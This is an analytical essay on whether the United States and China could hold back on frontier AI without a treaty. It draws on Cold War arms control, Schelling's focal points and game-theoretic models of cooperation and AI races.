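# Tacit restraint on frontier AI between the United States and China

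## What does it mean for rivals to hold back without a treaty?

Tacit restraint means that a state holds back from something it could do, expecting a rival to do the same, without a binding agreement between them. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it in several areas during the Cold War, and much of the theory dates from those years. The United States and China are now rivals in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and no treaty limits what either may build. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and probably some kind of inspection inside both countries. This raises the question of whether the two could hold back informally, by watching each other and matching each other's steps.

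Restraint differs from mere inaction because it depends at least partly on what a government expects its rival to do. A government that does not build a weapon because it has no money or no use for it is not restraining itself in this sense. From outside, the two cases can look identical. The American economist Thomas Schelling ran into this problem in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), when he looked for limits that the superpowers already kept. He noticed that the US government was strangely averse to civil defence, the protection of its population against attack, and suspected that officials feared opening a new branch of the arms race. But he listed it only as a possible case, because the aversion must have had other causes too.

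### Treaties, promises and unspoken limits

Restraint can be more or less formal. At the most formal end is the binding treaty, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted legal limits on their defences against missiles. (Even that was no guarantee: the United States gave notice and left in 2002.)

A political commitment is a government's public promise that has no legal force. The understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI seems to be one. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television the day after the two presidents met in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

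Rivals can also hold back through reciprocal unilateral measures, which are steps that each side announces and takes on its own, on condition that the other takes similar ones. The superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons this way in 1958, without signing anything. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed something much bolder, quoted in George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987). As part of a larger plan, the United States would send half its missile submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its bombers. It would then give the Soviet Union six weeks to do the same, and make the change permanent only if the Soviets did so.

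Finally, there are limits that nobody states. Around 1960, American bombers on patrol apparently stayed on their own side of certain lines, which the Russians could presumably recognise and to some extent monitor. As far as Schelling knew, neither government had described these lines to the other. The pilots communicated the lines by keeping to them, perhaps conspicuously.

A state gives up a good deal when it relies on tacit limits instead of a treaty. A treaty records who owes what and sometimes includes a right to inspect. Schelling admitted that unspoken limits are insecure, since nobody is even nominally committed to honour them. One advantage is that governments can keep limits they would never admit to. He expected both superpowers to abstain from nuclear weapons in a small war, even though both often denied in public that anyone could fight a serious war without them. He also doubted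 that writing this understanding down would make it much stronger. A limit that visibly rests on the enemy's self-interest may be more believable than one that rests on a claim of good faith.

### Why enemies have anything to bargain about

All of this assumes that two hostile states can both gain from the same arrangement. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats conflicts in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed as a rare special case, limited almost entirely to wars of extermination. Most conflicts are what game theorists call variable-sum games, in which the two sides' gains do not add up to a fixed total and some outcomes are worse for both. A striking trade union wants higher wages, but it also wants the employer to stay in business. A side wins such a conflict by doing well by its own values, whether or not it does better than its opponent.

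Schelling listed four interests that the superpowers shared. Both wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. They also had reason to avoid false alarms and loss of control, to keep a third country from dragging them into a war, and to save money by not buying weapons that would cancel each other out.

Tacit restraint does not depend on trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other would hinder rivals by confusing their reasoning about what they had in common. His models were ancient despots, who hated and distrusted each other and so exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

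This argument shows that enemies can share an interest, but not that the interest is large enough to outweigh the incentive to get ahead, which has to be settled case by case. It also leaves open whether two self-interested states would keep cooperating over many rounds with nobody to enforce the bargain.

### How an action can carry a proposal

Even if the two sides share an interest, they still have to find an arrangement, and tacit bargaining is one way to do it. Downs and Rocke define it as one state's attempt to manipulate another's policy choices through its own behaviour, without relying on formal or informal diplomatic exchanges. They call it bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary behaviour from both sides. A country bargains tacitly when it spares civilian targets in a war, hoping that its opponent will too, or when it answers trade barriers with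 a tariff.

The test moratorium shows how this happens. One side stops testing and lets the other see that it has stopped, as an offer that the other accepts by stopping too. Each gives up some improvement in its weapons, and each knows that if it resumed testing, the other probably would as well. That expectation discourages violations, as a court or a penalty clause would elsewhere, and Schelling regarded it as the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, signed or unsigned. He therefore counted the moratorium as real arms control, although it came about without detailed negotiations or a right of inspection. He believed that both sides had probably kept to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the year after he wrote.

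Restraint without a treaty is difficult because the rival has to read each action correctly. Schelling imagined the United States shifting its forces towards missile submarines. Submarines survive a surprise attack, so their crews need not fire in a hurry, and a force built around them is in that respect safer for both sides. Suppose Washington could make this shift only if Moscow made a similar one. Moscow might not realise this and see only more American missiles. Two governments can formally agree on a text while unsure of each other's motives, but in an informal negotiation the rival must understand the purpose of a step to know what would count as a fair response. Schelling acknowledged that a large defence bureaucracy and a divided Congress were unlikely to produce one coherent message and get it across to a suspicious enemy, but he thought it worth trying.

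Downs and Rocke caution that states seldom rely on purely tacit or purely formal means, and that the theory still applies when the two sides are also talking, though it explains more of what happens as they rely more on actions. This matters for the United States and China, whose governments talk to each other constantly. A hint in a speech, a new regulation and a private message from an envoy can all belong to the same bargain, so looking only for silent understandings would be a mistake.

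### Why limits settle in obvious places

Two sides that both want a limit still need to choose the same one. Schelling's answer was the focal point, a limit that both sides can recognize as the obvious choice without discussing it. He tested the idea by giving puzzles to a few dozen people. In one, two strangers had to name the same side of a coin to win a prize, and 36 people chose heads while 6 chose tails. In another, two strangers had to meet in New York City with no arranged place or time. Most people chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

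The puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict* where the players' interests diverge are more telling for rivals. In one version of the coin game, the players won only if they made the same choice, but heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, while tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 people who played B, 15 still chose heads, accepting the smaller prize because they expected A to expect that choice. Schelling also asked people to act as two opposing commanders who could not speak to each other. Each had to draw a line on a map for his troops to occupy, and their troops would clash if the lines did not coincide. Most people drew the line exactly along a river on the map, while the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines.

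Schelling's sample was, as he acknowledged, unscientific. Grand Central may have been popular only because he ran the test in New Haven, Connecticut. Governments with less in common than his respondents, such as those in Washington and Beijing, may not find the same choice obvious. Schelling himself put more weight on history, above all on poison gas in the Second World War, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield. A rule of "some gas" would have raised many questions, such as whether gas was allowed only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made military sense, and some might have been fairer, but two enemies who could not confer were unlikely to choose the same one, whereas both could understand "no gas" without explanation.

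The gas case is an imperfect example of restraint without a treaty. Schelling conceded that the understanding had antecedents, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed the use of gas in war, although the United States had not yet ratified it. Japan did use gas against Chinese forces, which had little means of replying in kind. That fits the view that fear of retaliation kept the limit in place. Because the rule was simple, each side knew where to stop, but each also needed a reason to observe the limit.

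The Korean War fits the same pattern. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and the fighting stayed within Korea, which is surrounded by water except in the north, where a river forms most of the border. Schelling thought that a limit on the size or targets of nuclear weapons would have been much harder to hold than a ban on using them at all. He applied the same reasoning to the test moratorium. If each side had picked its own permitted yields, altitudes and places, their choices would probably not have matched, and every ambiguous explosion would have weakened the understanding. Finely drawn limits also become harder to enforce as technology changes. During the test-ban talks, somebody worked out "decoupling", a technique for disguising an underground explosion, and a ban then looked harder to police than it had the year before.

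When rivals rely on a limit because it is obvious to both, that limit may favour one of them or inconvenience both, and there may be no other obvious limit to choose. Once someone breaks it, the two sides may not find another in time.

One side can make coordination more likely by speaking first. Schelling imagined two people in a plane, one of whom idly remarks that if he ever had to find somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. If they later have to jump and become separated, both will go to the hill, even if the other thought the remark stupid. A one-sided statement can therefore create a focal point without any reply. But a government may refuse to discuss limits on war, because a rival that believes a war could never stay limited will be more careful about starting one.

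### What there is to restrain in AI

Frontier AI differs from bombers and warheads in that private companies build it. In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In China, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A government that wanted to hold back would have to make its companies do so, and the rival government would have to notice.

These companies depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training, in which a model acquires its abilities from data, occupies great numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months for the largest models. US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Bessent said in AsiaOne's report that the controls leave Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the best chip China can buy under licence. In the same week, the US Commerce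 Department moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A modest Chinese training run may therefore reflect a shortage of chips rather than restraint.

"Holding back on AI" could mean several quite different things:

- **The scale of training.** The two countries could cap the compute that goes into any one model. A cap of this kind is a matter of degree, closer to "some gas" than to "no gas".
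- **AI that automates AI research.** Developers could refrain from handing the design of the next generation of models over to the current one, or could keep people in charge of each step. The concern is that progress might become too fast for anyone to supervise, or for a rival to answer. Most of this work happens inside companies, out of sight.
- **The release of dangerous models.** A company could withhold a model that would help its users to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anybody can run a copy. Nobody can recall them afterwards.
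- **Military and cyber use.** Governments could keep AI away from certain decisions, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, or certain targets, such as the other side's power grid.

A limit on one of these four leaves the others open. Bessent, for example, said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Cold War experience also suggests that some of the four are more promising than others. Schelling observed that the superpowers' tacit understandings mostly concerned what they did with their weapons, and much less what weapons they possessed. Rules about military use resemble those understandings most closely. A cap on training limits what a country may have, and Schelling found few tacit limits of that sort.

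In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They have not agreed on any limit to AI development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said in November that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant.

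## When can rivals cooperate with nobody to enforce it?

No court can make a great power keep an agreement the way courts can make companies honor contracts. States therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, as the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) noted in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Two rivals may both want a limit even though each would gain by breaking it. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, to work out when self-interest alone would make rivals keep such a limit.

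### Why a single round ends in a race

Suppose that two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on a weapon or to race. If both hold back, each receives the reward, R. If both race, each receives the punishment, P. If only one races, it receives the temptation, T, and the state that held back gets S, the "sucker's payoff". The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod, who made the repeated form of the game famous in the 1980s, used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. A state's payoffs are then:

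| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State races | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state does better by racing in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither has to be aggressive or foolish for this to happen. A promise beforehand would not help, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

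### How the future can make restraint pay

Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today faces a response later. How much this matters depends on the "shadow of the future," the weight a state gives to later gains and losses when it makes a decision now. Game theorists measure it with the discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points today, and a point in the round after that 0.81. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end.

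Now suppose that both states follow a harsh rule: hold back until the other races, then race for ever. A state that keeps the limit receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats receives T once and P in every round afterwards, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition for restraint to last:

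**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With Axelrod's values this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, keeping the limit and cheating are both worth 6. If δ is 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and cheating only 14. If δ is 0.3, cheating is worth about 5.4 and keeping the limit about 4.3.

Under this condition, restraint is also easier when both sides dread a race. If racing were worth 2.5 a round instead of 1, δ would have to be at least 0.8, because the threat of a race would deter cheating less. All of this assumes that a cheated state can still retaliate, which it cannot do if cheating lets its rival win for good.

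A known end date would also undermine tacit restraint. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both countries would race then. Because both would race in the last round anyway, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod (2000) therefore stressed that the players do not know when the game will end, which gives them both a reason and a chance to build cooperation on reciprocity.

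Even a high δ does not guarantee restraint. If each state expects the other to race, both will race, however much they care about the future. The condition only means that once both expect restraint, neither gains by abandoning it.

### Tit for tat

Racing forever after one violation is a drastic threat, and a government might not want to carry it out. Tit for tat is a milder rule, under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through two tournaments that Axelrod ran between computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat won both the first, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. In the second, Axelrod did not tell entrants how long the matches would be, so that they could not write programs that cheated at the end.

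Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five properties. It never cheated first, it retaliated when cheated, and it went back to cooperating once the other player did. It was also simple enough for others to understand, and it was not designed to outscore its opponent. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall by drawing high-scoring cooperation from many different opponents.

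This result holds up, but only for players much like the original ones. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit for tat because the entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Overall, the programs cooperated on 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues mixed the original entries with 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's did best of the originals, finishing 16th. The leaders cooperated with each other and seem to have exploited weaker players. Reciprocity is a good policy among players who reciprocate, but a government does not know whether its rival will.

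### Moves that the rival misreads or does not see

Tit for tat has a well-known weakness, which is that a single mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. Suppose two states are both playing it and one takes a harmless step that the other mistakes for cheating. They then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both racing at the same time. Over a long enough period, the two states spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes, and each averages only 2.25. Making mistakes rarer delays this decline but does not change the long-run average.

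When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, tit for tat lost its lead. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average player. The test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors. The usual remedy is to let an apparent violation pass sometimes, which breaks the cycle of retaliation, but a rival can exploit a player who forgives too easily.

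Governments often struggle to cooperate because neither knows what the other saw. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish misperception, seeing a rival's action wrongly, from misunderstanding, not knowing how the rival saw one's own. If Beijing misreads an American step and responds, and Washington does not know about the misreading, the response looks like unprovoked aggression. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo but China saw as a major escalation. In their model, a single misperception can start a long conflict between states that both wanted peace, and such conflict can remain fairly likely even as misperceptions become extremely rare.

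Slow detection does a different kind of damage, because it makes cheating more profitable. If a state can cheat for *k* rounds before its rival responds, it collects T in all of them, and the condition for restraint becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5 when the rival responds after one round, about 0.71 after two, 0.84 after four and 0.93 after ten. δ also depends on how long a round lasts. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) points out that if a state can detect and answer a rival's move within a week, each round in effect lasts a week. Few governments care much less about next week than about this one, so δ is close to 1. A secret AI project that a rival would discover only after two years is much harder to deter than a missile test it would notice the same day.

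In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) modeled the delay before states can detect and answer cheating. If they could do so instantly, nobody would gain by cheating and enforcement would not be a problem. He found some support for this idea in the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and US administrations argued that any arms control agreement would therefore be unenforceable. The two sides bargained more seriously in the early 1960s over nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where each could easily tell if the other had resumed testing and then resume its own. But Fearon thought that concerns about monitoring were only part of the explanation, since several American officials preferred a build-up anyway.

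### Acting alone, bargaining tacitly or negotiating

Uncertainty affects some routes to restraint differently from others. Downs and colleagues compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways to slow an arms race, using examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war. They considered four sources of uncertainty. A rival may misrepresent its intentions, or intelligence about it may be poor. A state may see a rival's action accurately but mistake its purpose. And a government may not fully control its own forces or officials, so their actions convey something it did not intend.

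They found that these uncertainties can start a race between states that would not race if each knew the facts. Better information could therefore sometimes end a race without changing what either side wants. They also found that unilateral action can have unpredictable results. Suppose a state builds defences instead of offensive weapons, and these make each of its rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival might buy fewer weapons, since each now achieves less for its price, or it might buy more to keep the same striking power. Its choice depends on how sensitive it is to cost, which the state building the defences may not know.

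Negotiation lets a state explain such a step, but the two sides must then agree on terms. Fearon lists the study by Downs and colleagues as one of several in which states often failed to cooperate because they could not find terms both would accept, rather than because they feared cheating.

Two years later, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke looked more closely at tacit bargaining with a computer simulation of two states adding to their arsenals. One state could make cooperative gestures of different sizes. Its rival might match them, continue its own build-up regardless, or act as a cautious reciprocator, answering each gesture with a smaller one. If the first state cut its planned increase by ten weapons, a cautious reciprocator might cut its own by only five, and the first state could easily mistake this for a refusal.

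Downs and Rocke tried seven strategies, and the best choice depended on how likely the state thought each kind of rival was. A state that is fairly sure its rival will reciprocate can open with a generous move that would be wasted on a rival set on building. Downs and Rocke also included a bias in how states perceive each other. They wrote that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible" and that a smaller one would be historically naive. If they were right about the history, tacit bargaining between hostile states works only in a narrow range of conditions.

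### When both sides race only from fear

The discussion so far has assumed that each state would most like to race while its rival holds back, but each may prefer that neither race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after an example by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but each will go after a hare if he doubts that the other will help. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the same structure in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain how states that want only security can end up in an arms race.

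The payoff for mutual restraint, R, is now larger than the payoff for racing alone, T. The condition on δ is then met even if the states care nothing about the future, because a state that expects restraint has no reason to cheat. Its choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. Swapping two of Axelrod's values makes mutual restraint worth 5 and racing alone worth 3. With these payoffs, a state will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. But if holding back while the rival races is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 85% sure.

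Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows how small doubts about a rival can grow into large ones. In its model, each government knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a few find weapons so cheap or attractive that they would arm whatever the rival did. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that getting ahead is worth 0.1, and that falling behind means a loss of 20. Only 1% of possible governments would then arm regardless. But a 1% risk of losing 20 leads others with low costs to arm too, which raises the share to 3%. That higher risk persuades more to arm, and the share rises to 7%, 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%, although almost none of them wanted to arm.

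The doubts stop spreading if governments with low costs of arming are rare enough that each new fear creates few others. They also cannot take hold if both sides know what one government wants. A state that could prove its intentions might therefore prevent the race even if its rival's stayed unknown, though the scrutiny may expose things it needs to hide.

Proof is hard to get, and most of what governments can offer each other is cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. Such talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would race whatever the other said. Baliga and Sjöström found that it can still help indirectly in an assurance game, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and would therefore claim to be peaceful.

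In this model, governments are normal, fairly tough or very tough. Normal governments send a conciliatory message and mean it, while very tough ones send the same message and arm anyway. Fairly tough governments care most about not being caught unarmed, so they send an aggressive message, which makes the outcome predictable. If both governments send aggressive messages, each has shown that it is not very tough, and both hold back. If only one does, both arm. Because fairly tough governments identify themselves this way, few of those that still sound peaceful are dangerous, and normal governments can risk trusting one another. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

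This works only if each side treats the other's messages as informative. The historical examples that Baliga and Sjöström cite are mixed. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed, apparently in good faith, that Britain and Germany stop building warships for a year, and Germany refused. In 1935 Adolf Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of Britain's fleet, with no intention of keeping to it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

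It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a state is racing because it wants to win or because it is afraid. Bessent's remark that American companies needed to keep their lead in AI suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but an official who mainly feared falling behind China could also have made it. If fear is the main motive, reassurance between Washington and Beijing could achieve a good deal. If each would rather be ahead than have both hold back, they need a way to detect cheating and a credible threat to respond to it.

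### Why a long future can delay a deal

Expecting to deal with each other for decades can help rivals cooperate, but Fearon argued that it also makes them bargain harder over terms. Rivals nearly always have more than one possible limit to choose from, and they rank the options differently. If a limit might last 30 years, a slightly better version of it is worth a lot, and another year of holding out for it is a comparatively small loss.

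He modelled this as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different deals and each waits for the other to give in, though both are worse off without a deal. Patience makes a limit easier to keep, but in this model it also delays agreement. In one example, each state's preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other deal, measured against having no deal, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case, they take a year on average to agree. By the same formula, the delay is two years if they discount by 5% and five years if they discount by 2%.

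Fearon thought this explained the early Cold War better than the simple repeated game. Both superpowers expected a long rivalry, which should have favoured restraint, yet they raced for years. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He was prepared to pay for an arms race because he expected the other side to give in first. In the talks that produced the 1972 limits on missiles, both sides could check compliance by satellite, and the main obstacle was agreeing on which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

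This result may depend on the model, which allows only two possible deals. In some models where states can offer any compromise, they agree at once. Fearon also admitted that it is hard to measure how much leaders discount the future, so he could make only rough comparisons between cases.

His model also implies that, between states that would suffer equally from a race, lopsided limits are harder to enforce than even ones, because the side with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. Suppose a state would gain 1.5 a year by cheating undetected, lose 1 a year in a race, and discount the future by 10% a year. It will keep a limit worth 0.5 a year to it as long as its rival would catch and answer any cheating within about nine years. If the limit is worth only 0.2 a year, the rival must respond within six and a half years. A cap that froze one country's lead in AI would therefore need closer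 monitoring than one that both considered fair.

Tacit restraint may avoid some of the haggling, since Fearon acknowledges that an obvious focal point can bring agreement sooner. But the state that does worse under such a limit may be the first to test whether anyone would notice a violation.

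## Does the prospect of a decisive AI lead destroy the incentive to cooperate?

A state can punish a rival for cheating only if it gets a chance to respond. In a missile race, it can build more missiles itself. Some people expect AI to be different, because the first state with a sufficiently powerful system might be able to stop everyone else from catching up. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's version of this view, "They win and you lose," in order to dispute it. If Ash is right, a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead before anyone had a chance to punish it.

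### How a permanent win changes the sums

In the earlier example, with δ at 0.9, keeping a limit was worth 30 and cheating only 14. Now suppose that cheating also carries a chance q of ending the game at once, with a prize worth 100. If the attempt fails, the cheater gets the usual 14. Cheating is then worth

100q + 14(1 − q),

which is more than 30 once q exceeds 16/86, or about 19%. Even a state that cared a great deal about the future would break the limit for a one-in-five chance of winning outright.

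Winning is worth less if the winner might lose control of its own system. If there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe with a payoff of −100 for the winner, the expected value of winning is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. Cheating is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 16/36, or about 44%.

| Chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe | Value of winning | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
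|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 19% |
| 10% | 80 | 24% |
| 25% | 50 | 44% |
| 35% | 30 | never |

These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out what happens to the state that kept the limit. That state loses permanently and might also suffer a catastrophe. Fear of that outcome gives each side a reason to break the limit first, even if neither much wants a decisive lead.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, presents a more general version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Two countries each choose whether to develop it at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting its risks. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c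 because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of succeeding first.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution and a race are both stable. For example, if x is 0.3 and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the gain from accelerating is 20, so caution can last only if both countries believe the shared cost exceeds 20.

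Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, which ends the game. The chance that nobody reaches it in a given round, p, plays a similar role to the discount factor. When p is close to 1, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries cautious, provided that caution gives them higher payoffs than racing in the rounds before AGI. As AGI comes to seem imminent, p falls and the threat deters them less. This suggests that rivals would find it easier to start restraint while AGI still seems far off. The model is of limited use for studying a pause, however, because it assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that the countries' speed does not affect its chance of arriving in each round.

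### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions necessary for a decisive AI lead. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, or see where it was heading and intervene. A superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it will not risk losing a major city to do so. The superintelligence would have to remove that risk before China could react.

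In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because its holder would need to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would all have to hold. But they accept that a small lead could compound if better models speed up work on their successors. An advantage might also be large but temporary. The loser would then eventually recover, and the return of later rounds would restore some of the threat of retaliation.

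Governments may act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, whether or not that fear is realistic. Patell and Guest worry that China or Russia might attack to stop the United States from gaining one, even at some risk of nuclear war, and an American promise not to exploit its lead would be hard to believe once the United States had the power to break that promise. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar point about Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing thought that American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

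### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They accept that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it, but say a state would have to survive three dangers to benefit from winning. Its rivals would have good reason to attack before it finished. It might also lose control of a system able to overpower every army, including its own. Finally, whoever controlled the system at home would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

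They see only three ways for the leader to avoid the risk of attack. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could keep the project secret, but the buildings, electricity and staff involved make that unlikely. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

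If both governments believed all this, each would prefer mutual restraint to winning, and the race would be an assurance game, in which each needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. But a government can accept the dangers and still race, as Katzke and Futerman themselves show with an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it believed that American restraint would reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

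Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a mutual pause to be stable. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control. A safe win is worth 1. If the states are level and the loser gets nothing, a mutual pause is stable only when a loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser still gets 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.8. When the loser gets nothing, each state would pause regardless of what the other does only if the ratio reaches about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

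The states in this model choose only once, so they cannot retaliate. Restraint depends entirely on fear of the technology, and the prospect of a decisive lead does not remove that fear. Roussel and colleagues believe it is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. But they concede that competition still dominates, and much of their evidence concerns researchers and the American public.

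People may not respond to danger as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a different maximum risk in each of three treatments. Their unsafe choices varied with who was ahead and who was behind, rather than with the level of risk. The players were not governments, and each player's risk fell only on that player, so the result may not apply to a shared catastrophe. Still, it is a reason to doubt that rivals will automatically become more careful as the technology becomes more frightening.

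Even rivals that want to stop may each wait for the other to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would stop once the risk of disaster was high enough, but only if their competitors stopped too. When the companies cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, much like the one in Fearon's account of arms talks.

### What rivals learn by watching each other

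In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that knowing each other's progress makes two racing states safer in some races but not in others. In their model, each state divides its effort between performance and safety. More safety makes the winner's technology less likely to cause a disaster, which would hurt both states, but it also makes winning less likely. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by neglecting safety.

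Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from recklessness and the leader can be careful with less risk of losing. If they learn that they are nearly level, both have a reason to cut safety. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's effort on safety is proportional to its lead, up to a maximum, so two states that know they are exactly level put nothing into safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, over the whole range of possible gaps, openness was safer than secrecy in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones.

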